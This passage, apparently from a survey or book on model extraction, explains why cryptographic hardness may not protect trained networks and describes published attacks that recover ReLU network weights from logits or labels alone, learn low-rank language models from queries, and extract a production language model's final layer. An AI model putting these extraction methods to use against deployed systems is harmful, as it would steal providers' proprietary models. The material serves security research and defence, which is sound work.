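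Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee rules out only exact copies. The attacker might still obtain a copy that agrees with the victim on 99% of ordinary inputs or does the task equally well. To rule out such copies, the provider would need to show that very many of the functions the attacker considers possible differ substantially from one another on ordinary inputs, and that the attacker cannot use the permitted answers to tell them apart.

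Extraction can still fail when the query cap is above the minimum. The answers may determine the victim model completely, while the only known way to find it is to search through 2<sup>16,000,000</sup> candidates. Any remaining protection then comes from the limit on t.

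## Security that depends on learning being computationally hard

For some functions, a handful of answers contains enough information to determine the secret inside, but computing the secret from them would take longer than the age of the universe. If a victim model behaved like one of these functions, an attacker with limited computing time t could not copy it, however they chose their queries. Bogdanov and Rosen, in *Pseudorandom Functions*, quote an early challenge of this kind from Alan Turing. He had set up a small program on a Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number.

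### Functions that look random

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali formalized this idea in *How to Construct Random Functions* by defining a pseudorandom function as a family of functions F<sub>s</sub>, one for each secret key s. Anyone who knows s can compute F<sub>s</sub>(x) quickly. Without the key, no computationally bounded adversary can tell F<sub>s</sub> from a truly random function R, which gives every input an independent random output.

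The definition is framed as a game in which a referee picks either F<sub>s</sub>, with a random key, or R. The adversary queries the chosen function on any inputs it likes and then guesses which one it faced. Its advantage is the probability that it guesses "pseudorandom" when facing F<sub>s</sub>, minus the probability that it does so when facing R. The family is pseudorandom if every polynomial-time adversary has a negligible advantage.

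Leslie Valiant pointed out in 1984 that nobody can efficiently learn such a function, even with chosen queries. Suppose that some attacker makes q queries, takes t steps and produces a copy that is right on 99% of random inputs, where each answer is a single bit. Anyone could then use the attacker to win the game:

1. Run the attacker, send its queries to the unknown function and hand back the answers.
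2. When the attacker outputs a copy, pick a new input at random.
3. Query the function on the new input and compare the answer with the copy's prediction.
4. Guess "pseudorandom" if they match and "random" if they differ.

If the function is F<sub>s</sub>, they match 99% of the time. If it is R, its value at the new input is a coin toss independent of everything the attacker saw, so they match half the time. (The attacker might already have queried the new input, but for k-bit inputs the chance of that is at most q/2<sup>k</sup>.) This gives an advantage of about 49 percentage points for one extra query and very little extra computation, which contradicts the definition, so no such attacker exists.

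The same reasoning limits weaker copies. If nobody with these resources can gain an advantage above α, then the copy's expected fidelity on uniformly random inputs is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{q}{2^{k+1}} + \alpha.$$

With a pseudorandom function, an attacker with bounded computing power can hardly do better than guessing at random. This protection is much stronger than that of networks that hide a single unusual answer, which are easy to copy with high fidelity.

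The limit on t is essential. For a 128-bit key, the learning bound in the previous section shows that about 9,300 random examples with one-bit answers are enough for 99% fidelity with 99% probability. An unbounded adversary can achieve this by trying every key until one fits all the examples.

The protection also assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Bogdanov and Rosen explain that pseudorandom functions exist exactly when one-way functions do. If P = NP, every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. Neither kind of function would then exist, because a proposed key is easy to check against the answers and a matching key would therefore be easy to find.

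### A cipher that two queries determine

Block ciphers such as AES, the standard used across the internet, show how much q and t can differ. With a 128-bit key, AES maps each 128-bit input block to a 128-bit output block. Cryptographers model it as a pseudorandom permutation, which is like a pseudorandom function except that no two inputs share an output.

Suppose an attacker queries one block and records the answer. There are 2<sup>128</sup> possible keys, and a wrong key gives the recorded answer with probability about 2<sup>−128</sup>, so on average about one wrong key also fits. A second query removes the ambiguity, because a wrong key matches both answers with probability about 2<sup>−256</sup>. The expected number of wrong keys that fit is then 2<sup>128</sup> × 2<sup>−256</sup> = 2<sup>−128</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>−39</sup>.

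An unbounded adversary therefore needs two queries, but a bounded one who knows no shortcut has to try keys one at a time, and more queries do not help. The table assumes a machine that tests 2<sup>60</sup> keys a second.

| Keys tried | Time | Chance of having found the key |
|---|---|---|
| 2<sup>60</sup> | 1 second | 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> |
| 2<sup>80</sup> | 12 days | 4 × 10<sup>−15</sup> |
| 2<sup>100</sup> | 35,000 years | 4 × 10<sup>−9</sup> |
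| 2<sup>128</sup> | 9 trillion years | 1 |

Even an eavesdropper who chooses no queries soon has enough information to identify the key. In *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, Rivest describes Shannon's "unicity distance", the amount of intercepted text at which only one key should give a sensible message. It equals the key length in bits divided by the redundancy of the language, which Rivest puts at about 2.3 bits per letter for English. For a 128-bit key, that is about 56 letters.

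This cipher would be almost equally secure whether queries were capped at one or at a billion. Ball, Ducros and colleagues observe that learning theory usually lumps samples and computing time together, which would hide the difference between limiting queries and limiting computing time. The figure of 2<sup>128</sup> trials holds only if there is no much faster way to find the key. Cryptographers believe this about AES but have not proved it.

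### Putting the cipher inside a neural network

A neural network can carry out a cipher's steps with the key stored in its weights, so some neural networks are as hard to copy as the cipher. But a cipher accepts only zeros and ones, while a network accepts any real numbers, so an attacker might learn something by querying values such as 0.3 or −0.001.

Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, closed this gap for ReLU networks, whose neurons compute max(0, z). They started with a network f that computes a pseudorandom function on bits, and used a construction by Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi to extend it to real inputs. The new network first turns positive numbers into 1 and negative numbers into 0, except in a narrow strip around zero, where it gives values in between because a ReLU network cannot jump from 0 to 1. A second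 group of neurons subtracts from the output when any number is in or near the strip. Inside the strip, it subtracts at least 1, which forces the output to 0.

As a result, the answer to any real-valued query z depends only on f's answer at the rounded input and on a correction that the attacker can compute alone. Anyone with query access to f could answer all the attacker's real-valued queries, so the attacker learns nothing more from them than from querying f directly.

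By the theorem, if networks with L hidden layers and a size polynomial in d can compute pseudorandom functions of d bits, then no efficient learner can copy networks with L + 2 hidden layers to within a mean squared error of 1/16, even if it can query any point. The error is averaged over Gaussian inputs, whose features are independent draws from a bell curve. For comparison, a copy that always answers 1/2 has an error of about 1/4. A copy with an error of 1/16 could be off by 1/2 or more on at most a quarter of inputs, because the squared error on each of those is at least 1/4. Rounding its output would then predict the hidden bit about 75% of the time, which Valiant's argument rules out.

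How deep the network must be depends on the cryptographic assumption:

| Assumption | What it says is infeasible | Hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Decisional Diffie–Hellman | Telling g<sup>ab</sup> from a random element of certain groups, given g, g<sup>a</sup> and g<sup>b</sup> | 6 |
| Learning with Errors | Telling linear equations with small random errors from random data | A constant that the theorem does not specify |

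The choice of assumption matters if the attacker might have a large quantum computer, which could break Diffie–Hellman with Shor's algorithm. In *Quantum hardness of learning shallow classical circuits*, Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram (2019) assumed that quantum computers cannot efficiently solve a variant of Learning with Errors, which researchers believe to be true. Under that assumption, they proved that constant-depth circuits of majority gates, which are close relatives of neural networks, are hard to learn even for a quantum attacker with quantum queries.

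Hardness also depends on the network's depth. Chen and colleagues note that an efficient algorithm can learn any ReLU network with one hidden layer if it can make queries. Their theorem proves hardness starting at six layers, under the Diffie–Hellman assumption, so neither result covers the depths in between. Proving hardness for shallower networks the same way would require pseudorandom functions in shallower circuits, and whether these exist is a longstanding open question. For attackers who see only random examples, the same paper proves hardness at two hidden layers, under an assumption related to Learning with Errors.

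"Hard" here means only that no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d succeeds. The theorem does not rule out an attack that takes d<sup>log₂ d</sup> steps, even though at d = 100 that is about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> steps, or 80 minutes on a 4-gigahertz processor. Calculating a value for t requires a specific cipher and key length, and an estimate of the best attack on that cipher.

### Three other hardness results

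Discussions of extraction often cite three other theorems as evidence that networks are hard to copy. All three are correct, but they rule out far fewer attackers than a pseudorandom function does.

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1989 that training a network of three neurons is NP-complete. The task is to decide whether some setting of the network's weights fits every example in a given list of labelled examples. If P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can do this for every list.

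The theorem applies only to a learner whose answer must take the form of that tiny network. Rivest's survey gives a simpler example of why this restriction matters. Finding a rule of the form "(a and b) or (c and d)" that fits a set of examples is NP-complete, but a learner can learn the same rule efficiently if allowed to write it as "(a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d)". Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, calls results like Blum and Rivest's representation-dependent. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who trains a larger network than the victim's, as attackers often do, or one who chooses helpful queries, since it concerns the worst-case set of examples.

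Valiant's argument has no such loophole, because it requires only that the copy predict correctly. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, by Michael Kearns and Valiant, states the consequence for circuits that if one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can learn all circuits of some polynomial size, whatever form its answer takes. This requires a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, since the problem has to be hard for random keys and not just in the worst case.

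The second theorem, proved by Jagielski and colleagues, is that testing whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even when both sets of weights are known. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, the problem of deciding whether some of a given list of numbers add up to a target. One network always returns 0. The other has three hidden neurons and returns something other than 0 only when the 1s in its input mark numbers that add up to the target, so the networks are equivalent exactly when no such numbers exist. With the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 14 and the target 17, the second network returns something other than 0 only for the input (1, 0, 0, 1), because 3 + 14 = 17.

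This does constrain exact extraction. An algorithm guaranteed to copy every network exactly would have to tell these two apart, and the only way to do so through queries is to submit a solution to the puzzle. But an attacker who is content with high fidelity can ignore a difference that shows up on one input in a billion. And an attacker who happens to have an exact copy can use it without being able to prove that it is exact. The construction is also easy to defeat when the weights are short. With 1,000 features and 16-bit whole-number weights, a standard method solves the puzzle in about 65 billion steps, which takes seconds. (A similar construction based on logic puzzles works with small weights, at the cost of another layer.)

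Jagielski and colleagues also cite a theorem by Abhimanyu Das and colleagues that a statistical-query learner needs a number of samples exponential in the network's depth to learn a deep network with random weights. Such a learner sees only averages over many inputs, each accurate to within some tolerance τ, and never individual answers. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a copy, fits this description, so the theorem suggests that an attacker would struggle to distil a deep random network.

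The theorem does not apply to an attacker who uses individual answers. Suppose the secret is a subset of the d input bits and the function returns whether an odd number of the bits in that subset are 1. According to Chen and colleagues, a statistical-query learner with tolerance τ needs on the order of 2<sup>d</sup>τ<sup>2</sup> queries to distinguish this function from random labels. For d = 100 and τ = 0.001, that is about 10<sup>24</sup> queries. An attacker who solves linear equations needs little more than 100 random examples. An attacker who can choose inputs can find the secret in 100 queries by setting one bit at a time to 1. The theorem also does not cover attacks on trained networks, because its proof relies on random weights, which training changes.

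### From hard networks to a trained model

Chen and colleagues' theorem shows only that *some* large ReLU networks are hard to learn from queries, so a provider cannot infer from it that a computationally bounded attacker would be unable to copy its own large ReLU network. The hard cases are typical of networks built around a random key, but nothing suggests that ordinary training produces such networks.

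There is good reason to think that the computational hardness of learning does not protect a provider's model, because an efficient learning algorithm produced that model. If a pseudorandom function had generated the correct labels in the provider's training data, training would have failed, and there would be no useful model to steal. A model that does well on new inputs is evidence that somebody with enough data and computation can learn the task. An attacker who has similar data and uses the victim model to label it should be able to learn the task too.

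This reply has limits. "Efficient" learning might still take 10<sup>25</sup> steps and a private dataset, and an attacker may have neither the computing power nor the data. The reply also concerns only task accuracy, and the victim model's mistakes may be harder to learn than the task. The pattern of mistakes depends partly on the random starting weights and the order of the training data, which the attacker doesn't know. The provider could also add a pseudorandom function on purpose, which matters for some of the defences discussed later.

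The hardness results also don't cover the photographs and sentences that customers send. Valiant's argument concerns uniformly random bits, and Chen and colleagues' theorem concerns Gaussian noise. A network could classify photographs in a simple way and act like a cipher on noise. Nobody could efficiently copy its behavior on noise, but a thief would only need its behavior on photographs. Rivest remarks that cryptanalysts usually look for the exact key because ciphers tend not to have good approximations, but the attacks in the earlier sections show that image classifiers do.

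The structure of real data does not by itself guarantee that a model is easy to copy on ordinary inputs. Many researchers believe that natural data lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Kiani, Wang and Weber, 2024) shows that even a one-dimensional curve that never bends sharply can wind through exponentially many corners of a high-dimensional cube, and that random examples from such a curve can be as hard to learn from as random bits.

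Learning becomes easy if a polynomial number of samples covers the manifold, so that almost every new input lies close to one already seen. The attacker can then reuse the answer to the nearest recorded input, because the output of a network with bounded weights cannot change much over a short distance. Covering an m-dimensional manifold of volume 1 to within a distance ε takes roughly 1/ε<sup>m</sup> samples. At ε = 0.1, that means 1,000 samples for three dimensions but 10<sup>20</sup> for twenty. Kiani and colleagues think that real data probably fall between their easy and hard cases, with a dimension that varies from place to place. Their hardness results apply to attackers who see random examples, so they are weaker evidence about attackers who choose their queries.

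### Language models of low rank

For language models, by contrast, researchers have proved that a certain kind of structure makes a model efficient to copy, and there is some evidence that real models have this structure.

*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) treats a language model as a probability distribution over texts of T tokens. This distribution defines a table with a column for every possible opening of a given length and a row for every possible continuation. Each entry is the probability of that continuation given that opening. Even with only two kinds of token and texts of 40 tokens, the table for openings of 20 tokens has about a million columns and a million rows.

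The model has rank S if, for every length of opening, at most S columns can produce all the others by adding and subtracting multiples of them. If S is 10, an attacker who knows ten well-chosen columns, and how every other column combines them, knows the whole table. Liu and Moitra proved that an attacker can learn any such model with a number of queries and a running time polynomial in S, T, 1/η and the number of possible tokens. With probability at least 1 − η, the copy differs from the victim by at most η in the probability it assigns to any set of texts.

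The attacker needs very little from the interface. In each query they submit an opening and receive one continuation drawn at random, as they would from a service that returns only text. The attack has to overcome two difficulties:

- The columns are far too long to write down, so the algorithm estimates a compressed version of them. It looks for a small set of openings from which it can build every other column without using large multiples, because large multiples would magnify errors in the estimates.
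- The copy writes one token at a time and re-expresses its current state in terms of a new set of openings at every step. Small errors could grow exponentially with the length of the text. Liu and Moitra prevent this by solving an optimisation problem at each step that pulls the state back towards a valid probability distribution.

This is possible because the attacker chooses the openings. Low-rank models include hidden Markov models, an older type of language model that moves between a fixed number of hidden states. Some of these can encode the "noisy parity" problem, a version of the odd-or-even puzzle above in which some answers are wrong. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can solve it from random samples. If they are right, an attacker who only collects unprompted output can't learn these models efficiently, even though one who writes prompts can.

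Modern language models are much more complicated than hidden Markov models, and the theorem would be of little practical use if their rank were enormous. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for low rank in the logits instead of the probabilities. They built tables of the logits of likely next tokens for combinations of up to 10,000 openings and 10,000 continuations, then measured how well a low-rank table could approximate them. The approximation was good for a wide range of open models. Its quality hardly changed as the tables grew, which suggests that the pattern extends to the full table, though that is too large to write down. The structure was absent at the start of training and appeared early in pre-training.

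In one experiment, they expressed a target prompt as a combination of unrelated prompts, some of them strings of random tokens, and generated replies to the target while querying the model only on the unrelated prompts. The replies were coherent, and their token probabilities were closer to the real model's than those of earlier checkpoints from the same training run. An attacker who did this would never submit the target prompt, so a filter that blocks certain prompts would not catch it.

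Golowich, Liu and Shetty built on their measurements in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), which proves that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn a model from logit queries if a table of rank r approximates the model's logits closely enough. The attacker has to see the logits of every possible next token for any prompt they submit, which is much more than Liu and Moitra's attacker needs and more than many providers now offer. Random samples are again not enough, since even models of logit rank 2 can encode noisy parity.

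The theorem does not yet cover the models the researchers measured, because it requires the approximation error to shrink like 1/r<sup>C</sup> for some large constant C. For OLMo2-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, the error shrank like 1/r<sup>0.1</sup>. At that rate, increasing the rank from 5 to 500 removes only about 37% of the error, and halving the error requires multiplying the rank by 1,024. Golowich and colleagues also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. At rank 4,000, the copy produced readable sentences that did not always make sense, including one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

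I would not treat this gap as protection, because the theorem gives conditions that guarantee one algorithm will work, and an attack can succeed without meeting them.

 

The hardness and learnability results are consistent. If pseudorandom functions exist, a model whose next word depends on one cannot have a small logit rank, because an attacker could efficiently learn a model that did. But the newer theorem averages the approximation error over text that the model is likely to write. A model could therefore have a low approximate rank and still compute a pseudorandom function when given a rare prompt. The copy would write ordinary text much as the victim does but answer that prompt incorrectly.

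## Recovering weights directly: from exponential to polynomial running time

Nobody has proved how much computation it takes to recover the weights of an ordinary trained network from its answers. A provider who wants to rely on limits to t can only estimate how long the best published attack would run. In 2020, the best attack on ReLU networks had to search through 2<sup>256</sup> combinations for each layer of 256 neurons. In 2023, a new method replaced that search and took 32 minutes for eight such layers.

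*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats extracting a ReLU network's weights as a problem of breaking a cipher. The network corresponds to the cipher and its weights to the secret key, and the attacker may choose any inputs. The goal is a functionally equivalent copy of the network, apart from tiny rounding errors.

### Finding a neuron by the bend it makes

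When the input to a ReLU network moves in a straight line, the output changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off, at which point the rate changes abruptly. An attacker who sees logits can compare the rate at different points on the line and locate each abrupt change by binary search. An input at which exactly one neuron is about to switch is called a critical point.

Suppose this neuron computes max(0, w · x + b), and the rest of the network multiplies the result by a on its way to the output f. From the critical point x, the attacker takes a tiny step of length ε forwards and backwards along feature i. All the other neurons behave linearly over such a short distance, so their effects cancel out, leaving

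$$f(x + \varepsilon e_i) + f(x - \varepsilon e_i) - 2f(x) = \varepsilon\, a\, |w_i|,$$

where $e_i$ is a step of length 1 along feature i.

For example, a neuron that computes max(0, 3x<sub>1</sub> − 2x<sub>2</sub> + 1) has a critical point at (1, 2). If a = 2 and ε = 0.001, the formula gives 0.006 for the first feature and 0.004 for the second, so the sizes of the weights are in the ratio 3 to 2. To compare their signs, the attacker steps along both features at once. Two weights with the same sign would give 0.010, but the result is 0.002, so the signs are opposite. The weights must be proportional to (3, −2) or (−3, 2), and the position of the critical point then gives the bias. The scale does not matter, because the next layer's weights can compensate for it.

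The attacker cannot tell from the bend which of the two candidates is right. The functions max(0, z) and max(0, −z) differ by z, which is linear, so they bend in the same place and by the same amount. But one is active where the other is zero, and rescaling the next layer cannot correct a wrong choice.

The whole attack works through the network one layer at a time:

1. Find critical points for every neuron in the layer.
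2. Calculate each neuron's weights and bias, up to a common sign.
3. Settle the signs.
4. Remove the layer, by calculating what it passes on for any input, and treat the next layer as the first.

Carlini and colleagues used this attack on a classifier of handwritten digits with 100,480 parameters. It took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output was never off by more than about 4 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. The number of queries was only about 30 times the minimum calculated by assuming one 64-bit answer for each 64-bit parameter. An earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues used 1.2 million queries on a network of the same shape, but with errors of up to about 34.

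### The missing signs

The digit classifier had a single hidden layer, so the attacker could control exactly what its neurons received and determine their signs one at a time. Deeper layers are harder because the attacker has less control over their inputs. For instance, an attacker cannot feed arbitrary values to the second layer, because ReLU neurons in the first never output a negative number. Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs in a layer unless the layers narrowed enough to give the attacker this control. They demonstrated the attack only on networks with at most a few tens of neurons in each layer after the first.

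With 256 neurons there are 2<sup>256</sup> combinations, about 10<sup>77</sup>. A machine that tested 2<sup>60</sup> of them per second would need about 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> years. The 2020 attack still needed only a polynomial number of queries, so the answers contained the information the attacker needed. An unbounded adversary could have used the attack on such a network, and only the limit on t prevented a bounded adversary from doing so.

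*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) removed this obstacle by finding each neuron's sign separately, even in layers whose inputs the attacker could not fully control. Its main method, the "neuron wiggle", starts at a critical point of the target neuron. The attacker chooses a small change to the input that affects this neuron much more than the others, then applies it in both directions. The ReLU blocks the change on the neuron's inactive side but lets it through to later layers on the active side, so the output usually moves more on the active side.

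A single comparison can mislead because the other neurons also react a little, so the attacker repeats the test at other critical points. About 200 points per neuron were enough in most layers. The last hidden layer needed a different method, because a neuron with a very small output weight hardly affects the network's output, however much the attacker changes the neuron's value. For that layer, the attacker can solve a system of linear equations to find all the signs at once.

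Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested these methods on an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights. They found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. At 4 gigahertz, that is about 2<sup>51</sup> processor cycles for the whole network, compared with 2<sup>256</sup> possible sign combinations for each layer. The 32 minutes doesn't include finding the critical points and calculating the weights, which already took polynomial time.

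### Attacks that see only labels

All these attacks need numerical outputs. Earlier papers, including those of 2020 and 2023, described returning only the label as a defence against functionally equivalent extraction, according to *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024). That paper presents the first such attack that works from labels alone.

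According to the paper, the attack takes about n × 2<sup>n² + n + k</sup> steps for a network with n neurons in k hidden layers. With two hidden layers, that is 17 million steps for four neurons but about 2<sup>426</sup> for twenty. Later papers describe the number of queries as polynomial, but in the original analysis it also has a factor of 2<sup>n</sup>. The attack handled only classifiers with two classes, and the demonstrations involved at most four neurons.

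A polynomial-time algorithm followed within months. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab et al., 2024) uses the shape of the decision boundary, the surface on which the label changes, for example from "dog" to "car". The boundary is flat where no neuron switches, because the logits are linear there, and it usually bends where a neuron switches. An attacker who sees no scores can therefore still find critical points, though only those on the boundary.

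To reach the boundary, the attacker runs a binary search between two inputs with different labels. The attacker follows the boundary until it bends, then measures its direction on both sides of the bend. This takes one search per input feature on each side, or 1,568 searches per bend for a model with 784 features. The attacker then groups the bends that come from the same neuron and uses them to calculate that neuron's weights, again up to a sign.

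To determine the sign, the attacker walks away from the bend in both directions along the boundary until a neuron in a later layer switches. This tends to happen sooner on the active side, where the target neuron passes changes in its input on to later layers. The comparison is much less reliable than one based on logits. Carlini and colleagues estimated that determining the sign this way takes about 100 bends per neuron in the first layer and 1,000 in later layers.

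Carlini and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier with 935,370 parameters and 832 hidden neurons. The test did not show that an outsider could extract this network, because the program read the boundary's direction and the neurons' switches from inside the victim model. The test also left out the time needed to group the bends, which they expected to take weeks with the most straightforward method.

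Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, timed the original method's grouping step on a small sample and extrapolated to the first layer of the same architecture, with 100,000 bends. They estimated that it would take about 826,000 hours, or 94 years, whereas their own method took 6.4 hours. The original method does a large matrix calculation for every pair of bends, while the new one estimates a neuron's weights once from each bend and then compares the estimates with a simple product. Both methods run in polynomial time, so a provider could not have inferred from that alone whether this step takes hours or decades.

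This test still used the victim's internals to find the bends. Chen and colleagues used only labels to attack a smaller network with 64-neuron layers. They recovered the second layer's weights, up to sign, in 4.2 hours with 1.8 billion queries, but recovered only 26 of the 64 neurons in the third layer.

### Neurons that almost never switch

Finding a neuron's bend requires inputs on both sides of it. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, objected that some neurons in deep networks are almost always on or almost always off, so an attacker may never see them switch. If a neuron is off for one random input in a billion, a million random inputs have only a one in a thousand chance of including one that turns it off.

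Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons in each hidden layer on images of digits and of clothing, then fed them random inputs. The rarest neuron state in each layer became exponentially rarer with depth. When they ran the 2024 search for bends, the number of bends it found for each neuron was roughly proportional to how often that neuron switched. The polynomial attack could therefore need exponentially many queries for a deep enough network.

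A neuron that is always off does not harm the attack, because it contributes nothing to the output. Leaving out a neuron that is always on distorts the weights the attacker calculates for the next layer, because that neuron contributes a linear term. In the experiments, collecting more bends reduced this error at first but could not remove it.

The same paper describes a workaround. A neuron that is always on acts as if it had no ReLU, so its weights combine with those of the next layer, and the attacker can recover the combination from bends in that layer. The resulting copy can be wrong on the rare inputs that do switch the neuron off. It may therefore have almost perfect fidelity on random inputs without being functionally equivalent, as with the networks that hide a single unusual answer.

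The exponential running time that Ito and colleagues found applies to a particular way of searching for bends. A search that uses the layers already recovered to steer inputs towards the rare cases might avoid it.

### A complete attack from labels alone

In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) report what they believe is the first complete hard-label attack on trained deep ReLU networks carried out without looking inside the victim network. The researchers who developed the 2024 method had recently demonstrated a complete attack, but on an artificial network of 32-neuron layers whose specially chosen weights made the signs much easier to find.

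The new attack determines the signs without additional queries. The direction of the decision boundary includes a contribution from the target neuron's weights only on the active side of a bend. The attacker has already measured the direction on both sides, so they can calculate how closely each one lines up with the neuron's weights. Chance alignments can hide the difference at a single bend, but over many bends the alignment varies more on the active side. In a simplified model of the network, the variance is about three times as large on that side, and about 45 bends are enough for a clear result.

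In a test on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, this method found 506 of 510 signs using 50 bends per neuron, and a further check corrected the other four. The older boundary-walking method found 337 using the same bends, and guessing would have found about 255. Both methods were given exact values for everything except the signs, so the test measures only how well they find signs.

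The complete attack worked on much smaller networks, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. Ito and colleagues recovered every neuron except those that were off for at least 99% of random inputs.

| Training images | Hidden layers | Queries | Time to calculate weights up to sign | Agreement on random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 5.3 billion | 25 seconds | 98.5% |
| Digits | 6 | 106 billion | 66 minutes | 99.9% |
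| Clothing | 4 | 5.3 billion | 2.5 minutes | 100.0% |
| Clothing | 6 | 106 billion | 47 minutes | 99.7% |

The agreement figures come from 100,000 inputs of pure noise, so they don't directly show how well the copies would match the victims on photographs.

The attack used almost all its queries to collect bends, at about 265,000 per bend. It would cost about $530,000 for a network with four hidden layers and $10.6 million for one with six, at the $0.0001 per query that Chandrasekaran and colleagues used. The networks have only about 14,000 parameters. In 2020, an attacker could make enough queries but lacked the computing power to determine the signs. The calculations in this attack take minutes or hours, and the main obstacle is the query budget q.

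The sequence of attacks shows how quickly the cost of settling the signs fell, first with logits and then with labels:

| Year | Attack | Answers | Cost of settling signs | Scale of the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Carlini and colleagues | Logits | Exponential in general | A few tens of neurons per layer after the first |
| 2023 | Canales-Martínez and colleagues | Logits | Polynomial | Signs of 2,048 neurons |
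| 2024 | Chen and colleagues | Hard label | Exponential | Four neurons |
| 2024 | Carlini and colleagues | Hard label | Polynomial | 832 neurons, using the victim's internals |
| 2026 | Ito and colleagues | Hard label | Polynomial, with no extra queries | Up to 96 hidden neurons, from labels alone |

### What the attacks assume

The original attacks share several assumptions about the victim model and its interface. Some of the 2026 papers relax them, mostly for small networks.

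| Assumption | Why it matters | Progress by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known architecture | The attacker must know how many neurons to look for in each layer | Recovered for small networks |
| Unrestricted inputs | The attacker takes tiny steps in any direction | Still assumed |
| High-precision arithmetic | Rounding can hide a bend, and errors build up from layer to layer | Studied separately, but still assumed in the main attacks |
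| ReLU neurons | Smooth functions have no sharp bends | Extended to some other functions when the attacker sees logits |
| Fully connected layers | Other designs produce different patterns of bends | Extended to small convolutional networks |

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that recovers the number and width of the layers along with the weights. The attacker first guesses that a layer has one neuron, then raises the guess until the recovered weights pass a test that fails for the wrong width. In one such test, the attacker builds two inputs, one of which should give the same output as a critical point. If the guess is too low, the overlooked neurons change the output and neither input matches.

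The largest network Shen and colleagues reported had 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons. With access to the raw outputs, the faster version of the attack took about 8 million queries and 44 minutes. In some runs on smaller networks, they supplied the correct signs, so those runs tested only part of the attack.

*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does the same for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image. The positions of the nonzero weights reveal the filter's size and how far it moves at each step. The method works with logits or hard labels, and it uses queries that the attacker needs anyway to recover the weights. On one small network, it used about 15% of the 1.5 million queries in the full attack. Hiding the architecture is therefore weak protection for small networks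 of these types.

The requirement for unrestricted inputs is harder to meet in practice. An image service may accept only whole-number brightness levels from 0 to 255, so the smallest step is 1/255 of the range, which may move the input past many bends at once. Providers also often run large models at 16-bit precision or lower to save money, while these attacks generally rely on 64-bit arithmetic.

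None of these attacks comes close to recovering all the weights of a deployed language model. The complete hard-label attack works on networks with about 14,000 parameters, and a model with a trillion parameters is about 70 million times larger. Language models also have attention layers, which combine information from different words, and connections that skip layers. Many use smooth functions in place of ReLU. The attacks in this section handle none of these features, so more queries and computing power alone would not be enough. An attacker who wants a model that behaves similarly can more easily train a copy on the deployed model's answers.

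### The last layer of a production language model

One attack did recover weights from language models that customers were using. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, published in 2024 by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, targeted only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a logit for each token. This layer has no ReLU and needs no search for bends. For a prompt x, it calculates

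$$\ell(x) = W\,h(x),$$

where h(x) is the internal state, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and W is the matrix of last-layer weights. The output ℓ(x) is much longer, with one logit for each of perhaps 50,000 tokens.

Each set of logits is a combination of the columns of W, so a table of logits for many prompts has a rank no higher than the length of the internal state. If the state has 1,024 numbers, the logits for 2,000 varied prompts have rank 1,024, and the attacker learns the width of the model. A standard matrix decomposition of the table gives both this rank and W multiplied by an unknown square matrix G. The attacker cannot determine G from logits alone, because WG acting on G<sup>−1</sup>h(x) produces the same logits as W acting on h(x).

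The attack recovered the last layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models in this form for less than $20. It also showed that their internal states had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, respectively. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the smaller layer would contain about 51 million weights, far more than any of the ReLU networks above. The researchers also found the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo's internal state and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000.

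The interfaces did not return all the logits, so the attacker first had to recover them with the token bonuses described earlier. After the researchers reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make it harder. One mitigation the paper proposed was to stop customers from using token bonuses and getting probabilities in the same query.

Such changes limit what the attacker can learn from each query. A limit on t would not have helped, because an ordinary computer can easily do the matrix calculation. But the attack depends on the last layer being linear, and it gives the attacker no way to remove that layer and continue to the one before it. An attacker cannot run the model with the last layer alone.

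### Proven costs and best known costs

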